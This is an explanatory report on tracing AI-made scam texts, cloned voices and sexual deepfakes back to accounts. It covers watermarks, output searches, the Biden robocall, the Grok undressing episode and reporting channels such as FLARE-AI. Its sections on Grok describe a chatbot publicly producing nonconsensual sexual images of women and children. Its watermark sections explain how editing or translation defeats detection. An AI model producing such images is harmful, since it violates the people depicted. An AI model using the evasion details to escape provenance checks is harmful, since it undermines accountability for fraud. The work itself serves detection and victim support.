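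A trial could settle much of the disagreement. A messaging service could give several developers 1,000 recently reported scam texts and the phone numbers and links connected to them. Each developer would search for the texts and, separately, for the numbers and links, and have its investigators confirm the matches. The participants could then publish how many scammers' accounts each search found, how many innocent users it flagged and how much staff time it took.

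## Tracing a cloned voice or a scam message to the account that made it

In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, urging them to skip the state's Democratic primary and "save" their votes for November. Within five days, the AI company ElevenLabs reportedly suspended the account that produced the recording. Few scam victims could expect such a quick result, but the public record of this case is unusually detailed.

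### From the first callback to the suspended account

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the US communications regulator fined the political consultant Steve Kramer over the calls, gives the most exact times. On the morning of Saturday 20 January, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, who sent back two versions of the fake recording a little over an hour later. On Sunday evening the telemarketing company Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls for Kramer, the last at 7:12 pm. The caller ID falsely showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. At about 6:17 pm a man who had just received one of the calls rang that number. The number received ten more calls by about 8 pm, and the former chair reported the matter to the state attorney general at 9:11 the next morning.

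The same day, the attorney general's office publicly asked other recipients to email the date, time, origin and content of the call (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit*, 2024). It did not specifically ask for recordings, but it already had one and gave Bloomberg a copy.

On 25 January, two days after the primary, Pindrop, a company that sells deepfake detection, named the AI tool likely used for the robocall. *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024) explains how the company's software filtered out noise and silence, cut the 39-second clip into 155 segments and compared it with speech from 122 text-to-speech systems. Pindrop estimated a 99% likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs or a system with similar components.

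ElevenLabs had a public tool for recognising its audio, but the tool failed on the phone recording. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account*, report that the tool gave the attorney general's copy a 2% likelihood of being synthetic or made with ElevenLabs, and Pindrop's cleaned copy 84%. A moderator in the company's support channel had explained that the tool needed the raw file.

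Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Bans Account Blamed for Biden Audio Deepfakes* (2024) cites an unnamed source who said that ElevenLabs had suspended the account by the evening of 26 January and had learned of Pindrop's findings that week. According to eNCA's *Biden robocall*, Pindrop's chief executive would not tell AFP whether his company had shared them. ElevenLabs would not discuss the case, so it is not publicly known how it traced the recording to one customer.

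The maker of the recording later confirmed that ElevenLabs had found the right account. *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (NBC News, 23 February 2024) reports that Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, showed reporters a message from ElevenLabs closing his account and what he said was the original audio file. He said that the recording cost him $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, that Kramer paid him $150, and that he hadn't known how Kramer would use it. Carpenter also demonstrated the technique on ElevenLabs with a reporter's voice, apparently through a new account, so the ban does not seem to have kept him off the service for long.

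### The separate search for the caller

The ElevenLabs account led to Carpenter, who had made the recording but not the calls. Officials found the caller separately, by examining phone company records. That method would have worked just as well if a human impressionist had recorded the message.

The Industry Traceback Group, the American phone industry's official body for tracing illegal calls, identified Lingo Telecom as the first company to carry many of the calls. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, and Life named Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, whose client was Kramer. Kramer had told Carpenter that nobody could trace the call, but the false caller ID didn't prevent the trace because it changed only the number that recipients saw. The FCC found that Lingo had wrongly given the calls the highest level of caller ID verification, which unintentionally made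 other phone companies less likely to suspect them.

The attorney general named Lingo and Life on 6 February, 16 days after the calls. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) mentions media reports about ElevenLabs but says investigators could not confirm them. The FCC's order, adopted in September, still cites Pindrop and NBC to identify the AI tool. Kramer admitted responsibility on 26 February, and the FCC fined him $6 million. But a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports.

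### Why this case was unusually easy

The White House said the next day that the voice wasn't Biden's. Journalists and audio analysts at Pindrop had a copy of the recording, and had good reason to examine it for free because it imitated the president. A grandmother who gets one call in her grandson's voice may have only her memory of it. Even if she has a recording, a company like Pindrop is unlikely to analyze it for free.

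The choice of AI tool also made tracing easier. ElevenLabs ran the voice model on its own servers and required a credit card for voice cloning, so it had an account to suspend. If Carpenter had run an open-weight voice model on his own computer, there would have been no account to find.

Even so, the suspension came too late to stop the calls, which had finished in about an hour on the Sunday. It could only have prevented Carpenter from making another recording with the same account.

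### Four ways to trace an item

A developer that receives a suspicious item has to find out whether its product made it and, if so, for which account. Watermarks and origin data can help answer the first question, but only the developer's own records can identify the account.

| Method | What it can identify | What somebody must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden watermark | Product | The developer's secret key |
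| Signed origin data | Product | The signed note, still attached to the file |
| Output search | Account | What the model produced, and for which account |
| Indicator matching | Account | Phone numbers, links and similar details from users' conversations |

### Hidden watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. A language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word, such as "payment" and "transfer", and normally picks among them with a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude's new system calculates this number from a secret key and the few preceding words. The watermark doesn't change how the text reads, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the word choices match.

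A watermark is easier to detect in longer text. Suppose, for simplicity, that each choice is between two equally likely words, and that watermarked text always follows the key while other text follows it half the time. Other text would then match the key on all of five choices in one text out of 32, and on all of twenty choices in about one out of a million. Facts and code offer fewer free choices, so they carry less of the pattern.

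Editing one word of a watermarked text weakens the watermark in the next few words too, because each word choice depends on the words before it. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 English words), with a target of wrongly flagging 1% of other text. After someone changes a quarter of the words, it catches 17%.

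Most scam texts are much shorter than that. A standard text message holds 160 characters, or about 40 tokens. A detector could do better by checking several messages from the same sender together, which is one reason to collect whole conversations. The five messages in a WhatsApp report would still be too short in total if each had only 15 words.

Translation can add a watermark to a message or remove one. If a scammer asks Claude to translate a message into Swahili, the translation carries Claude's watermark because Claude generates every word of it. If another program then translates the message into English, most of the watermark is lost because the words are replaced. A victim can also add a watermark by accident. If they ask Claude to translate a suspicious message and then report the translation, the reported text will carry Claude's watermark even if the scammer never used Claude.

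Researchers are trying to make watermarks survive translation by tying them to the meaning of the text. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) tested one such method with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. At the method's stronger setting, the detector caught 99.9% of unchanged passages, 54.3% of paraphrases, 52.1% of German translations and 29.9% of French ones. No other method in the comparison did better on translations. When the detector was set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked text, it caught 83.1% of paraphrases, 90.4% of German translations and 75.4% of French ones.

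The watermarks in use also differ in coverage. Anthropic began marking text to comply with the EU's AI Act but does so worldwide. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models whose text is marked, which include the current ones and many older ones, even when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. OpenAI planned to mark ChatGPT's text in the EU and left marking optional for businesses that build on its models. A scam compound in Cambodia would therefore probably get unmarked text from ChatGPT, and a company selling software to scammers has no reason to turn marking on.

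Few people can check the text marks so far. Anthropic offers its detector to organisations such as regulators, police, media and researchers, but not yet to the public. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations and says the company plans to give researchers access first.

Images and audio have more room for a hidden mark than text does. OpenAI has put Google's SynthID watermark in its images since May 2026 and in supported audio since July. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes such marks as more likely to survive a screenshot than information attached to the file, but it gives no detection rates. If the Poipet scammers made their fake passports and trading screens with ChatGPT today, a victim's screenshot might show where the images came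 from.

Victims can now check some of these files themselves. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced in October that anyone could use Google's detector for content from Google and its partners. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the service bars bulk queries, so a police website could not use it to check thousands of reports. OpenAI, however, lets organisations connect their own software to its checker for images and audio.

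A positive result from any of these watermarks doesn't identify the user. Anthropic states that its watermark contains nothing that could reveal a person, an organisation or a chat. However, a reporting channel would know from the result which developer to contact.

### Signed origin data

A developer can also attach a note to a file, recording which tool made it. The main standard for these notes comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes OpenAI. The developer's software signs the note with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public one. If somebody changes the note, the check fails. So a valid signature is much stronger evidence than a statistical pattern, and it works equally well on small and large images.

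The note is easy to lose, though. OpenAI warns that uploading, downloading, resizing or taking a screenshot can remove it, and a scam image has usually been through at least one of these before anyone reports it. A message typed into a chat has no file to attach the note to, so the method can't help with most scam texts, translated or not. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives figures for how often the note survives. A reporting channel could measure this quite cheaply by sending signed test images through popular messaging apps and counting how many arrive with the note intact.

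Reporting forms should ask for the original file as well as a screenshot. If the note is missing, the file may still carry a watermark. If both are missing, the result from OpenAI's checker is inconclusive, because the company's tools may still have made the image.

### Searching stored outputs for a match

The most direct way to find the account is to compare the reported item with the model's past outputs. To do this, the developer needs a record of those outputs, or of short codes calculated from them, and of the account that received each one. How long it may keep and search these records depends partly on privacy, and matters a great deal for slow frauds. In the New Jersey scooter case, the report came 101 days after the first payment. A developer that deleted conversations after 30 days would no longer have the earliest messages by then.

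An exact search is quick but fails if a single letter has changed. Breaking each message into overlapping groups of words makes the search tolerate small changes. For example, the invented message "Your earnings arrive once you finish today's tasks" contains six groups of three consecutive words. If the scammer replaces "finish" with "complete", three of the six stay the same.

Longer messages are easier to match after editing. A 100-word message has 98 groups of three consecutive words. Even if the scammer replaces every fourth word, 25 of those groups remain, far more than two unrelated messages would normally share. A search could therefore find a message after edits that would remove most of a watermark, because it compares the edited copy with the developer's stored original, while a watermark detector has only the edited copy.

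Short messages are harder to trace because many people write "Hi, how are you?" without AI. To trace them, the developer would need several messages from the same conversation, preferably with their dates.

Searching by words doesn't work across languages. A developer whose model wrote a Spanish scam message can find it if the victim reports the exact text, but not if a bank passes on only an English translation. The developer could search by meaning instead, but many separate scam groups offer easy money for liking videos, so such a search could mistake one group's messages for another's.

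A screenshot of a text message is easier to work with, because software can read the words and the search can tolerate a few misread ones. For AI-made images, the developer can store a code based on the image's general appearance. This code changes little when somebody resizes or compresses the image, but heavy cropping is harder to handle.

This method could have worked well on the Biden recording. The phone line had damaged the sound so much that ElevenLabs' own tool barely recognised it, but people could still hear the words. Pindrop concluded that someone had produced the voice by typing text into a text-to-speech system. ElevenLabs could have transcribed the call and looked for a customer who had recently entered a script containing "What a bunch of malarkey", but it has not disclosed whether it did.

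The developers discussed here have published much less about the accuracy of output searches than about watermarks, and there are no public figures for these searches comparable to the 80% and 17% for OpenAI's watermark. A developer could measure the accuracy of its searches by having staff generate test messages, edit and translate them, and then search for them among ordinary users' records.

### Matching phone numbers, links and wallets

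An indicator such as a wallet address can connect a report to an account even when the message has been translated or completely reworded, because the address stays the same. Even a very short message is enough if it contains the address. A screenshot is usually good enough, though one misread character would prevent an exact match. Phone numbers need converting to one format first, because 07700 900123 and +44 7700 900123 are the same British number.

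An indicator can lead to the account only if the developer kept it and the scammer typed or pasted it into the conversation. ElevenLabs probably never received the phone number in the robocall, because Voice Broadcasting added the sentence containing it after Carpenter had made the recording.

A match on that number could also have been worse than no match, because the number belonged to the family of the former party chair and might have led the developer to the account of one of the main victims. Caller IDs are therefore risky search terms. The address of a wallet that received the victim's money is safer, though people who ask a chatbot about a scam may paste that in too.

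There are few public results for this method either. OpenAI successfully matched an email address in its phishing case, but there is no public count of failed searches.

### How many matches are right

Suppose a developer receives 10,000 reported messages and runs them through a matcher that finds 80% of those its model wrote and wrongly matches 1% of the rest. These are about the same rates as for OpenAI's watermark on longer, unedited passages. Whether the matches are reliable depends mostly on how many of the 10,000 messages the model really wrote:

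| | 5% came from the model | 0.5% came from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from the model | 500 | 50 |
| Correct matches | 400 | 40 |
| Wrong matches | 95 | about 100 |
| Share of matches that are right | 81% | 29% |

The matcher is equally good in both columns. In the second there are simply fewer messages for it to find, while the pool of other messages that could produce wrong matches is about as large as before. In general, if p is the share of messages that came from the model, s is the share of those that the matcher finds and f is the share of other messages that it wrongly matches, then

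share of matches that are right = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

The developer can reduce false matches by making the matcher stricter. If the matcher wrongly matched only 0.1% of other messages and still found 80% of the true ones, about 80% of its matches would be correct even at the lower share. In practice, a stricter matcher also misses more true cases.

Loosening the limit on wrong flags helps less than the watermark researchers' figures might suggest. Suppose all 10,000 messages had been translated into French and 50 came from the model. If 5% of the other messages were wrongly flagged, the researchers' method would find about 38 of the 50 instead of 15. But investigators would have to examine about 535 matches instead of 114, and only 7% of them would be correct.

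The rate of wrong matches in an output search also depends on how much the developer has stored. Suppose an unrelated stored message has a one in a billion chance of wrongly matching a reported one. A search through 10 million messages would then produce a wrong match for about 1% of reports, and a search through a billion would produce one for 63%. Including the message's date in the report could prevent most of these mistakes, because the developer could search a few days of records instead of a year's.

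The choice of reports matters just as much. A random sample of messages reported through a spam button will include many that no AI wrote and others written by competitors' models. A messaging company that has already linked several senders to one group could supply a sample in which a much larger share came from the same model. Without such a sample, investigators would have to check about 140 accounts to find those behind 40 scam messages, though doing so may still be worthwhile.

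Even an unreliable matcher can help to measure a trend. In the second column, 1.4% of the reports produce a match. Since the developer knows that about 1% would match by accident, it can work out that roughly 0.5% came from its model:

(0.014 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) ≈ 0.005.

But this depends on knowing the rate of wrong matches very precisely. If the true rate were 1.4%, the developer would get the same number of matches even if its model had written none of the messages.

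### When the customer is a software company

The matched account may also belong to a company that sells scammers software like the tools the trafficked man in Myanmar used. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that worked with the Associated Press, interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines and examined two sets of such tools.

One tool, KT Smart Translation, connects to four AI translation services that cover more than 100 languages. It also has a role-play chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. Users can give the chatbot knowledge of a particular industry, which may help a poorly trained worker pose as an engineer or a trader. The other tool, 007TG, can manage conversations on 15 platforms, write automatic replies and pass a victim from one scammer to the next. A related 007TG product uses more than 20 American, Chinese and French models to report on workers' behaviour and changes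 in the emotional tone of targets' answers.

C4ADS studied the tools' source code, which can show which models they connect to but not how many scam messages each model wrote. The Associated Press reports in *How global scammers use US tech to fleece people* (ABC News, 2026) that the specialised scam software relied mainly on ChatGPT and Gemini. A blockchain analysis found that scammers who had bought the tools took in tens of millions of dollars. The Associated Press found no evidence that the American technology companies had done anything illegal.

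When a scammer uses another company's software built on a developer's model, even a perfect search of the developer's outputs leads only to the software company. OpenAI might find the exact reply that a victim reported, but under the account of a translation business, among many thousands of other translations. That business may be the only one that knows the scammer's payment details and location. If the business buys access through a cloud provider, there is another company between the developer and the scammer.

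Phone companies handle a similar problem by having each company in the chain name the next. Lingo didn't know Kramer, but it knew Life. Lingo later agreed to check its customers more thoroughly and paid a $1 million penalty. AI developers could use their contracts to create the same kind of chain. They could require business customers to attach a coded identifier for each user, and to look up the person behind it when a report leads there.

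A company that sells mainly to criminals can't be trusted to cooperate. C4ADS found no registered company that matched the details KT gave about itself, and both sellers advertised on Telegram and took cryptocurrency. A developer can still close such a company's account, which could interrupt many scammers at once. The interruption may be brief, because software that already connects to several models can switch to another. If the company is a genuine translation business with a few criminal users, closing the account would also cut off its honest customers.

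When a scam tool uses several models, each developer may also see only part of a conversation. Suppose the tool sends each message at random to one of four developers for translation. If a victim reports one message, there is a 25% chance that a given developer produced it. If the victim reports 12 messages, the chance that a given developer produced at least one is 1 − 0.75^12, or about 97%.

Many scammers who use scam software share the seller's account, so reports from victims who don't know each other can all lead to that account. In the example where only 29% of matches were right, the 40 correct ones might all point to one software company, while the 100 wrong ones would probably be scattered over nearly as many accounts. A developer could therefore start with the accounts that have several matches. It would have to allow for each account's size, because a large, honest translation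 company handles so much text that it would also collect some wrong matches.

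## Sexual deepfakes: when victims can see that AI was used

Most fraud victims can't tell whether AI wrote a message or produced a voice, but a woman who finds a nude picture of herself that she never posed for knows that somebody faked it. She may also recognise the original photo. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, describes a lawsuit by three Tennessee teenagers. One teenager's yearbook and homecoming photos had been turned into sexual images. Sometimes the victim also knows which tool made the picture. In early 2026, thousands of people knew because the chatbot Grok posted the pictures itself.

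### The Grok episode

xAI, the company that develops Grok, belongs to the same group as the social network X, and X users can call on Grok in their posts. In late December 2025 X introduced a button for editing images with it. Users soon asked Grok to alter photos of women with prompts such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", which The Express Tribune's *'Remove her clothes'* (2026) quotes. The results appeared publicly on X. Australia's online safety regulator had received complaints about such images since late 2025, according to Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, who followed official reactions around the world.

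| January 2026 | X and xAI | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | The Grok account admits "lapses in safeguards" | Paris prosecutors confirm an investigation, and India demands a report from X |
| 5 | | Britain's Ofcom asks X to explain itself by 9 January |
| 8 | | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 9 | X limits image editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers | |
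| 10–11 | | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 | X stops the Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothing | California's governor calls for an investigation |

The admission reported by Fatimah (2026) in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* may not have been a company statement, since the chatbot writes the posts on that account. Les Enovateurs' *AI-Generated Sexual Images* points out that the limit to subscribers would give X a name and a means of payment for each user, but it didn't stop those users from undressing people in images. The change on 14 January applied to all users in every country, whether or not they paid. However, *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that for pictures generated from scratch, X promised to block revealing images of real people only where they are illegal.

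Because the pictures were public, outsiders could estimate how many there were. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women. These figures don't measure how many of the people shown had consented. Bloomberg Government's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) describes thousands of undressing requests an hour at the peak.

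The largest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett) cites the group's figure of 3 million sexualised images within days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites its figure of 23,000 images of children, under 1% of the total. Vergnolle calls all 23,000 child sexual abuse material, which may go too far because a sexualised picture of a child isn't always illegal. The Australian regulator had reviewed a few such cases by early January and found none that met the legal threshold.

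The problem continued after the January changes. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that the magazine Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that it had misled consumers about Grok's safety and failed to stop the images from spreading. The company replied that it had "acted promptly" to tighten its protections. The European Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December.

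### One company with the complaint and the records

X didn't need a watermark or an output search to trace these pictures, because it ran the service where people complained and its sister company ran the model. Once a victim had filed a report, only the last of the five steps from harm to action remained.

That last step often seems to have failed. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) cites Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, who said her complaints to X staff about fake sexual images "went nowhere". Few victims could have had better connections to the company. Outsiders can't tell how typical her experience was, because X's latest transparency report doesn't cover the episode.

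Vergnolle's account suggests why even a well-traced complaint might go unanswered. Grok's safety team, responsible for preventing major harms, reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of its three reports so far mentions Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

Complaints to public authorities may have achieved more. Malaysia's regulator cited complaints from the public when it raised concerns, and French prosecutors acted after complaints from lawmakers. X made its two main changes while several governments were taking or threatening action. The timing suggests the pressure mattered, though X could already have been working on a fix.

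The most effective remedy was changing what Grok would produce, which blocked a whole type of request. Removing a picture helps one victim, and banning a user may help several. X didn't need to trace anyone to change Grok, only to receive enough complaints to notice the pattern.

Tracing still matters when a company or the police want to pursue an individual. Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that in July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexual images of adults and children. Techdirt notes that police have also arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases because X had reported them.

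### The 48-hour removal rule

Federal law did not yet give St. Clair and other victims a right to have the pictures removed by a deadline. The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. But its removal rules for platforms did not take effect until 19 May 2026.

Under these rules, the person in the picture, or someone they authorise, can send the platform a notice. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists what it must contain:

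- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a short statement that the sender believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual
- contact details.

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image, and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The FTC, which enforces the rules, tells platforms to make reporting easy for people without an account. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088. If the platform misses the deadline, the victim can report it on a website described in the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). One day after the rules took effect, the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen companies.

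The 48 hours start at the notice, not when the image first appears. If somebody posts a fake on Monday morning and the victim finds and reports it on Friday morning, the platform has until Sunday morning, six days after the post.

The procedure doesn't require the platform to tell the developer of the AI tool. The notice doesn't have to name the tool, and the FTC's guide lists no duty to pass the information on. The guide does encourage platforms to share hashes, short codes calculated from the removed images, through a service called StopNCII. Other platforms can then block the same images, but this doesn't help find whoever made them. Harlan and colleagues add that the removal rules may not apply to AI developers, because many don't host content posted by users.

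This is a serious gap, because a person with an AI tool can make new pictures faster than a platform can remove the old ones. The rule on copies covers only identical ones, so a second fake from the same photo needs a second notice. The developer could prevent a third by closing the account, but not if the fakes were made with one of the nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake models that Harlan and colleagues cite from a 2025 study.

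To alert a developer, a platform would first have to save the image and its details, because removal can destroy the evidence. The developer would also have to check the claim, since a notice contains only the sender's statement. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a helpline for victims, has warned that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints.

### Reporting forms on seven platforms

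A victim who knows which AI tool was used may still find no obvious place to name it in a report. Harlan and colleagues' study, which Harvard published in June 2026, compared how people report intimate images on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search. Between February and May, the researchers went through each reporting process as a user would and recorded the wording, required steps, categories and platform's responses. They also read each platform's published rules.

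This method works well for finding confusing forms, but it can't show how often or how quickly platforms remove real images. The researchers also acknowledge that they weren't in crisis themselves. One of them, Crockett, has advised StopNCII, which the paper recommends using more widely.

The platforms described the same abuse very differently. Reddit listed "Non-consensual intimate media" as a main category, while Facebook and Instagram put it under headings such as bullying or adult content. Snapchat's option was "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes". That wording implies that a real nude picture exists, so victims of a fabricated one might reasonably look for another option.

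Not every platform's rules clearly covered AI-made images either. Meta's and Reddit's did, but X's policy still referred to pictures that were "taken or appear to be taken" without consent. The paper's text lists TikTok among the platforms that mention AI, but its table does not.

All seven platforms offered a way to report without an account, though Reddit, Google and Snapchat encouraged people to sign in or give a username. Several had both a general form and a special one, without explaining which would get a faster answer. None gave a clear timetable for a decision. During review, TikTok and X hid the image from the person who had reported it but left it visible to everyone else.

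X, Snapchat and Google had a box where victims could describe what had happened in their own words. This is the natural place to write "he made it with Grok", but the researchers found that platforms don't make clear how they use these descriptions or whether a person reads them. Answers to an optional question about the tool would be much easier to sort. Unlike fraud victims, these victims would often know which tool was used, especially when a classmate or former partner made the picture and has boasted about it.

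In the platforms' published statistics, only X and Reddit count reports of nonconsensual intimate images separately, and their counts don't distinguish AI-made images from real ones. X received 76,392 of these reports in the second half of 2024. Reddit received 137,536 in the first half of 2025 and took action on 49.7% of them.

### Why images of children need a separate route

A victim can usually send a fake nude of an adult to whoever might help. If the picture shows a child, possessing or forwarding it may be illegal, and the US Justice Department says it will prosecute "any producer or possessor" of child sexual abuse material. A parent who emailed such a picture to an AI developer as evidence could be breaking the law.

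US companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline, which is run by a nonprofit, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Members of the public can also report there. NCMEC makes the reports available to police and asks websites to remove the images. In 2025, removal took an average of 2.6 days. NCMEC doesn't describe a step for telling the developer of the AI tool, so the developer may hear of a victim's report only if police ask for the developer's records.

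Hashes might let AI developers trace images despite the ban on forwarding them. NCMEC runs a service, also called Take It Down, that calculates a hash of a child's intimate image and shares only that code with participating platforms. In 2025 it received over 130,000 requests concerning more than 273,000 images and videos. An AI developer could compare these hashes with those of pictures its model produced, and might find the account that generated a matching image. However, NCMEC presents the list as a tool for finding and removing copies, not for tracing their source.

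The original photo could be an even better lead. If an abuser uploaded a girl's yearbook picture to an AI tool, the developer may have a record of that upload. Her parents can legally share the yearbook picture, and it stays the same no matter how many fakes the abuser makes from it. As with phone numbers, though, a match could point to an innocent user.

Companies can also warn each other directly. In *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, Potapov describes Lantern, a programme in which technology companies share signals about people who exploit children. It has handled more than two million signals and supported over 350,000 enforcement actions, but Potapov doesn't say how many involved AI tools.

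### What 1.5 million AI-related reports contained

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, of which 1.5 million had some connection with generative AI. Very few of these were about a newly made picture. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* gives NCMEC's breakdown:

| Subject of the report | Approximate number |
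|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with no usable details | 1,100,000 |
| Abuse images that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users working with or altering an abuse file, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Users uploading a file and typing prompts to try to create abuse images | 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as abusive chats | 3,000 |
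| Role of AI unclear | 133,000 |

NCMEC's total of more than 182,000 cases of people "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made abuse images combines the third, fourth and fifth rows. About 80% of these cases are in the third row, which includes people who gave an AI tool an existing abuse file without typing any instructions. Uploading such a file is a matter for the police, but it isn't the same as creating a new image.

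The reporting form caused confusion because it had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", which didn't show how AI was involved. Companies ticked it 485,000 times in the first half of 2025, and news reports took the number as evidence of a surge in AI-made images. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon, which had been scanning its training data for known images of real children, and that none of these concerned AI-made material. The FBI's "AI related" label for fraud complaints also doesn't show how AI was involved.

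Amazon's reports were almost useless to investigators. None of the 1.1 million had the location or suspect details that police needed. Amazon later had people check the reports and found that 99.6% were false alarms and 4,376 showed real abuse, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (August 2026). No law specifies what information a company's report must contain.

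xAI's reports show that better information is possible. The company sent more than 135,000 in 2025, and at first over 90% lacked the user details that police needed. NCMEC met with xAI's staff and eventually had to go to X Corp., the company behind X, to get the problem fixed. In a letter to the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, xAI's Fernández (2026) writes that by 10 January the company had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users. It now includes names, email addresses and internet addresses where it has them, and keeps the data for 12 months. In November Harrison Dupré still described more than 90% of xAI's reports as useless, but NCMEC had told the committee in August that they had improved.

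xAI also adds the user's prompt to reports when it is relevant. A prompt can show what somebody was trying to make, which neither the victim nor the platform hosting the picture may know.

Victims themselves filed about 5,700 of the CyberTipline's reports in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before but only one in 3,700 of the total. NCMEC doesn't publish how many of these reports mentioned an AI tool.

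## Reporting AI harms directly to developers: FLARE-AI and incident systems

The channels described so far mostly serve banks, police, phone companies and social networks. AI developers have their own reporting forms, but designed most of them for people who find faults while testing a model. FLARE-AI, an open-source website launched on 1 July 2026, is meant to connect these separate systems so that anyone can send one report to several of them.

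### One form for many recipients

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems before building the site. Four belong to AI developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google). The others include systems run by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the security coordinator CERT at Carnegie Mellon University, as well as public collections such as the AI Incident Database. The designers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

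They found five problems. Even AI researchers often didn't know where to send a report. Some systems accepted only reports of security weaknesses, and others only reports of harm that had already happened. Their forms had from 7 to 53 fields, yet most left out details that developers wanted, such as the model's version and whether the user reached it through a website or another company's product. There was little sign that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect several models. Only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal to submit.

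FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site refuses the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30. The core fields cover the AI system, the type of flaw, what happened and what harm it did. Optional fields include steps for reproducing the problem, evidence files and a session identifier, which helps the developer find the conversation in its logs.

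On the last page, the site suggests recipients. If the report names Claude, the site adds Anthropic. It can also add CERT for a security weakness, or an incident database for harm that has already occurred. The reporter can choose among dozens of recipients. The site then produces a file that the recipients' software can read, without keeping a copy.

Much of FLARE-AI's report delivery is still a demonstration. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that at launch the site could send reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produced a list of intended recipients and a file that the reporter had to download and send. Security researchers tested early versions with real flaws they had found, and the designers fixed the problems they pointed out. Nobody has yet measured whether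 FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### A scam victim fills in the form

Suppose a man in Leeds has lost £2,000 to a fake employer who recruited him by text. He suspects AI because the replies came within seconds at any hour of the night. He opens FLARE-AI and answers that harm has occurred. The next question, about a "flaw", is harder to answer because he doesn't know of one, and the model may have worked perfectly.

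Then the form asks which AI system was involved. The designers added an "unknown" option after security researchers asked for one, so he can continue without guessing. But the automatic routing to developers depends on the model's name, and without it the site has no basis for suggesting OpenAI over Anthropic. He could guess the developer himself, or select all of them, which would send most of them a report about another company's product.

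Several of the other fields also assume that the reporter used the model:

| Information | Researcher who found a flaw | Scam victim |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Usually knows both | Knows neither |
| Session identifier | Can copy it from the conversation | Only the scammer could have it |
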